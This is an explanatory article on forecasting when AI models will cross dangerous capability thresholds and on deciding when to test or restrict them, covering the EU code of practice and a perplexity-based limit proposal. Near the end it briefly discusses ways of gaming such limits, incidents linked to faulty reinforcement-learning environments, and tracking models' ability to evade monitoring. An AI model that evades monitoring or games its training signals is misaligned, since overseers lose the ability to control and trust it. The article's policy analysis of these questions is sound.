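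That leaves personal judgement, and the tournament's participants disagreed widely. The middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number must be able to justify doing so to those who disagree.

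Tetlock answers this kind of argument by saying that events that look unique usually belong to several broader classes, as Greece's exit would have. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him and accept that his argument may work for politics. Whether it extends to extinction depends on how much a weak analogy can tell us. In the shrinkage formula, a class that may differ greatly from the new case has a large τ, so its base rate gets little weight. But if we have no data from closer cases, the forecast still stays near the broad rate, with a very wide range, and τ itself comes from judgement.

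Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't solve the problem either. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident of a better logarithmic score for the first forecaster. The number is so large because only one event in a hundred in their example has a true probability below 1%. A test using only rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If each of 300 independent events had a 1% chance of happening, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did, so 300 forecasts could expose someone who gives 1% to events that almost never occur. But we would still have to assume that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI.

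The evidence so far suggests that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

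The objection is much weaker against forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Developers release new models every few months, testers run them on the same tasks, and forecasters soon find out how far off they were. Releases differ, but a forecaster can measure by how much and use that to decide how wide a range to forecast.

Forecasters can divide a question into parts to see which parts have base rates. In our invented case, past models provide evidence about whether the new one will score above 175. They provide much less evidence about whether criminals would get access to it and use it, and almost none about whether an attack would cause a disaster of unprecedented scale. A forecaster who multiplies the three probabilities should also report them separately, so that readers can see which come from data and which from judgement.

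## Deciding when to test or restrict a model on the strength of a forecast

In our invented case, the chance that the new model will exceed the threshold of 175 is about 3% using the trend alone, 16% using the three predecessors alone and 7% using both. Suppose the developer can run a full test before release. Suppose also that releasing a model above the threshold without knowing it would cost twenty times as much as the test, counting harm to other people. If $C$ is the cost of the test, $L$ the cost of a missed crossing and $p$ the chance of a crossing, testing pays when

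$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

A developer who used only the trend would skip the test, while one who used the predecessors or the combined forecast would run it.

The choice of base rate affects whether to test only if missing a crossing is between about 6 and 36 times as bad as running a test. The threshold for testing is about 6 times using the predecessors alone, 13 using the combined forecast and 36 using the trend. If the true ratio is 100, the developer should test whichever base rate is right. That is probably the case for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

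If a test misses some dangerous models, it takes a higher forecast probability of a crossing to justify running it. A test that detects 80% of crossings is justified when that probability is above 6.25%. For a test that detects 60%, the threshold rises to 8.3%, and the combined forecast is too low to justify testing. The developer should then look for better elicitation before giving up on testing.

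Restricting a model usually costs more than testing it, so a higher probability is needed to justify it. Suppose the developer can't finish a test in time, and delaying the release for a few months would cost eight times as much as a test. The delay is then worthwhile only if the probability is above 8/20, or 40%, and all three forecasts are well below that. But if the trend's growth rate had doubled at the start of the year, the probability would be 52%, and the developer should hold the model back until the test is done.

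### Caution in the threshold or in the probability

The 5% threshold already allows for the fact that a missed crossing is much worse than an unnecessary test. If a forecaster using the trend also doubles the chance from 3% to 6% to be safe, the developer will run a test that the original estimate doesn't justify. Doubling the chance has the same effect as treating a missed crossing as forty times as bad as a test, but nobody has argued for that figure, and people reading the forecast can't see it.

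The developer may also use the same forecast for several decisions, and a padded probability distorts all of them. Padding makes backtests harder to interpret too. If models given a 14% chance of crossing the threshold cross it 7% of the time, the forecaster may have been deliberately cautious or just wrong.

The case for deliberately cautious estimates is strongest when τ is poorly known. Six families are compatible with chances from 2% to 14%, which fall on both sides of the 5% threshold. If τ is 2, the chance is 2% and the expected loss without a test is 0.4 times the cost of the test, so testing wastes 0.6 times that cost. If τ is 10, the chance is 13% and the expected loss is 2.6 times the cost, so skipping the test wastes 1.6 times the cost. Someone who can't say which τ is more likely might reasonably choose to test, because the possible waste is smaller.

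A developer that wants to release on time has an incentive to favour a small τ, which is another argument for caution. A rule fixed in advance, such as always using the upper end of the interval, takes away that choice.

However, deciding by the upper end of a wide interval can mean testing almost every model. For a new developer's first model, increasing τ from 5 to 12.9 raises the chance of exceeding 175 from 3% to 15%, even though nothing suggests that the model is unusual.

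A better approach is to average over the plausible values of τ, as a hierarchical model does, and put any extra caution into the rule for acting. The developer could agree in advance to test if any of several reasonable priors gives a chance above 5%. The extra caution then doesn't distort the probabilities, and anyone can see how cautious the rule is.

### When to stop forecasting and test

Suppose the developer tests an early version of the new model, with a measurement error of 2 points, and expects the rest of training to add 3 points, give or take 2. The early result then predicts the final score with a standard deviation of about 2.8 (the square root of 2² + 2²), compared with 6.6 for the combined forecast. The shrinkage formula gives the early test a weight of 0.85.

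The table shows the forecast and the chance of exceeding 175 for two possible early results:

| Base rate | Before the early test | Early version scores 167 | Early version scores 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 160 (3%) | 168.8 (1%) | 172.4 (16%) |
| Both | 165.4 (7%) | 169.3 (1%) | 172.7 (19%) |
| Predecessors alone | 168 (16%) | 169.7 (2%) | 173.1 (24%) |

The forecasts start 8 points apart and end less than a point apart, so the choice of base rate hardly matters by then. An early score of 167 raises the combined forecast by about 4 points but lowers the estimated chance of exceeding 175 from 7% to 1%, because the test removes most of the uncertainty.

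Testing early can also save money. Suppose the early test costs a fifth as much as a full one, and the developer runs the full test only if the updated chance of a crossing exceeds 5%. Starting from the combined forecast, the developer would need the full test about 19% of the time. The expected cost, including that of the few crossings the developer would miss, is about 45% of the cost of a full test. More work on the base rates can't save nearly as much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the new model.

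An early test should get less weight if a lot of training remains. If the remaining gain is uncertain by 6 points instead of 2, the test's weight falls to 0.52, and the base rates matter about as much as the test. Reinforcement learning can produce gains much larger than 6 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits it with much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o.

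### Planning before there is a model to test

Developers still need forecasts to prepare tests and safeguards, because both can take longer to build than the time between an early version and a release. In our invented case, where the trend rises by 15 points a year, we can turn the forecasts into dates. These are the times, relative to the planned release, at which a new model from the family would have a 5% or 50% chance of exceeding 175:

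| Base rate | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 1.7 months after | 12 months after |
| Both | 1.1 months before | 7.7 months after |
| Predecessors alone | 3.5 months before | 5.6 months after |

If a new test takes six months to build and has to be ready when the chance reaches 5%, a developer using the trend would start building it about four months before the planned release. A developer using the predecessors would start more than nine months before. An early version of the model may not exist at either date, so the developer has to choose a base rate.

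Forecasts also help us choose tests that will still be informative when the model arrives. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and that companies have since stopped publishing MMLU results. In our invented case, a forecast of about 165 suggests preparing a test with a difficulty near 165, where small differences in capability change the score most.

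### Broad triggers and comparisons with earlier models

Safety frameworks and laws use both broad and narrow evidence to decide which models need close attention. The EU's AI Act uses a broad trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. In a statement published with it, the chairs who led the drafting warn that the Act's threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, although they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They recommend raising the threshold or considering capabilities as well as compute.

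Anthropic has used a trigger that measures capability more directly than compute does. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the company tracked general capability with a version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its scaling policy. Unlike compute, an index reflects gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, but the developer can calculate a model's score only after training it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, proposes combining capability triggers with benchmarks that measure safety, so that general ability alone doesn't determine whether a model is tested or restricted.

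Narrow comparisons are mostly useful for reducing testing. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's least demanding assessment compares a new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe. This works well for a smaller or cheaper model but doesn't help with one that its developer expects to be the most capable yet, since no earlier model has similar scores.

### What the EU code asks about forecasts

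Under the code, each developer divides a risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. The developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties, but it can choose the base rate. In our invented case, the median date would be between 5.6 and 12 months after the planned release, depending on the base rate.

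The code suggests forecasting general trends, such as growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, as one way to study a risk. It also calls for lighter tests during development, at points the developer can define by time, training compute or stage of training. The developer can therefore use a broad trigger to decide when to start measuring the model directly.

A forecast alone can also require action. Under the European Commission's code, developers who can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable have to act before proceeding, such as by restricting the model or keeping it off the market. But the code doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable" as a probability, so a developer could read it as 5% or 50%. In our invented case, those readings lead to opposite decisions.

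When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, the code calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This applies the caution to the threshold, in line with the calculation above. In our invented case, a 5% chance corresponds to a margin of about 10.9 points, so the developer would test if the combined forecast were above 164.1. If a backtest showed that such forecasts typically miss by 8 points instead of 6.6, the margin would grow to 13.2. If past forecasts had been 3 points too low on average, the forecaster should add 3 points to the forecast itself, because that corrects a known error.

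### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers can also avoid some of the code's requirements by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer needs to know it well. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

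- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous skill, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators before release, and the developer doesn't have to give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. METR (2025) includes both similarly safe models and timelines to higher tiers in a template that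 developers can adapt for their own frameworks.

The code's comparison is stricter than a forecast from close analogues, because the developer has to test the new model and can't rely on its similarity to earlier models in the family. It also covers both general ability and the dangerous skill, so a model that has improved only at cyber attacks would fail. The new model in our invented case would probably fail too. If it came out six months after its latest predecessor, we would expect it to score about 7.5 points higher from the rising trend alone.

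Measurement noise makes the comparison harder to pass than it looks. With three independent benchmarks and no allowance for error, a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a one in eight chance of scoring no higher than it on all three. Developers therefore need some allowance, but a generous one would let more capable models pass. The code calls for a wide safety margin where the evidence is uncertain, which suggests that developers should run each benchmark enough times to keep the allowance small.

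Evidence from similar models can increase a developer's obligations as well as reduce them. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even another company's, can be grounds for updating a model's risk report.

### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a very broad trigger for the whole industry. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

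$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss, and perplexity is $e$ raised to this power. A log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published figures measure how well the models predict computer code they had not seen in training.

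Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would therefore promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

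A broad measure such as perplexity has an advantage here. Developers can't use close analogues to foresee a skill that no earlier model had, but perplexity can show them that a model is moving beyond the range of earlier models. It doesn't show which skills will appear, though. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of perplexity.

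凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. Loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Developers could also easily change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

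Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models indicates roughly how much the first drawback matters. If it also applied to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. In our invented case, the trend would then take about 1.9 years (range 1.3 to 2.9) to rise from 160 to 175, instead of one year. Progress could be faster than this if companies moved spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and Ivanov isn't sure the estimate would hold under a cap.

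Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could cheat. Their example is a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give zero probability to a token that occurs. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but catching subtler ones might require inspecting the training data and trying to bring out hidden abilities.

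Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their log-perplexities are then 0.92 and 0.67, and only the second is below Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for such comparisons.

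Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that developers discover but don't use. Companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit holds, and capabilities could rise very quickly if someone stole those methods or a company abandoned the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time and could be the start of a broader standard, though they would prefer one that also slowed research on pretraining methods.

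The objections are stronger against using perplexity as a limit on training than against using it as a trigger for testing. Halting training is expensive, so it needs stronger evidence of danger than loss alone can provide. Extra tests cost much less, so an unexpected fall in loss could justify them even if it were often a false alarm. Kaplan instead proposes tracking other measures alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
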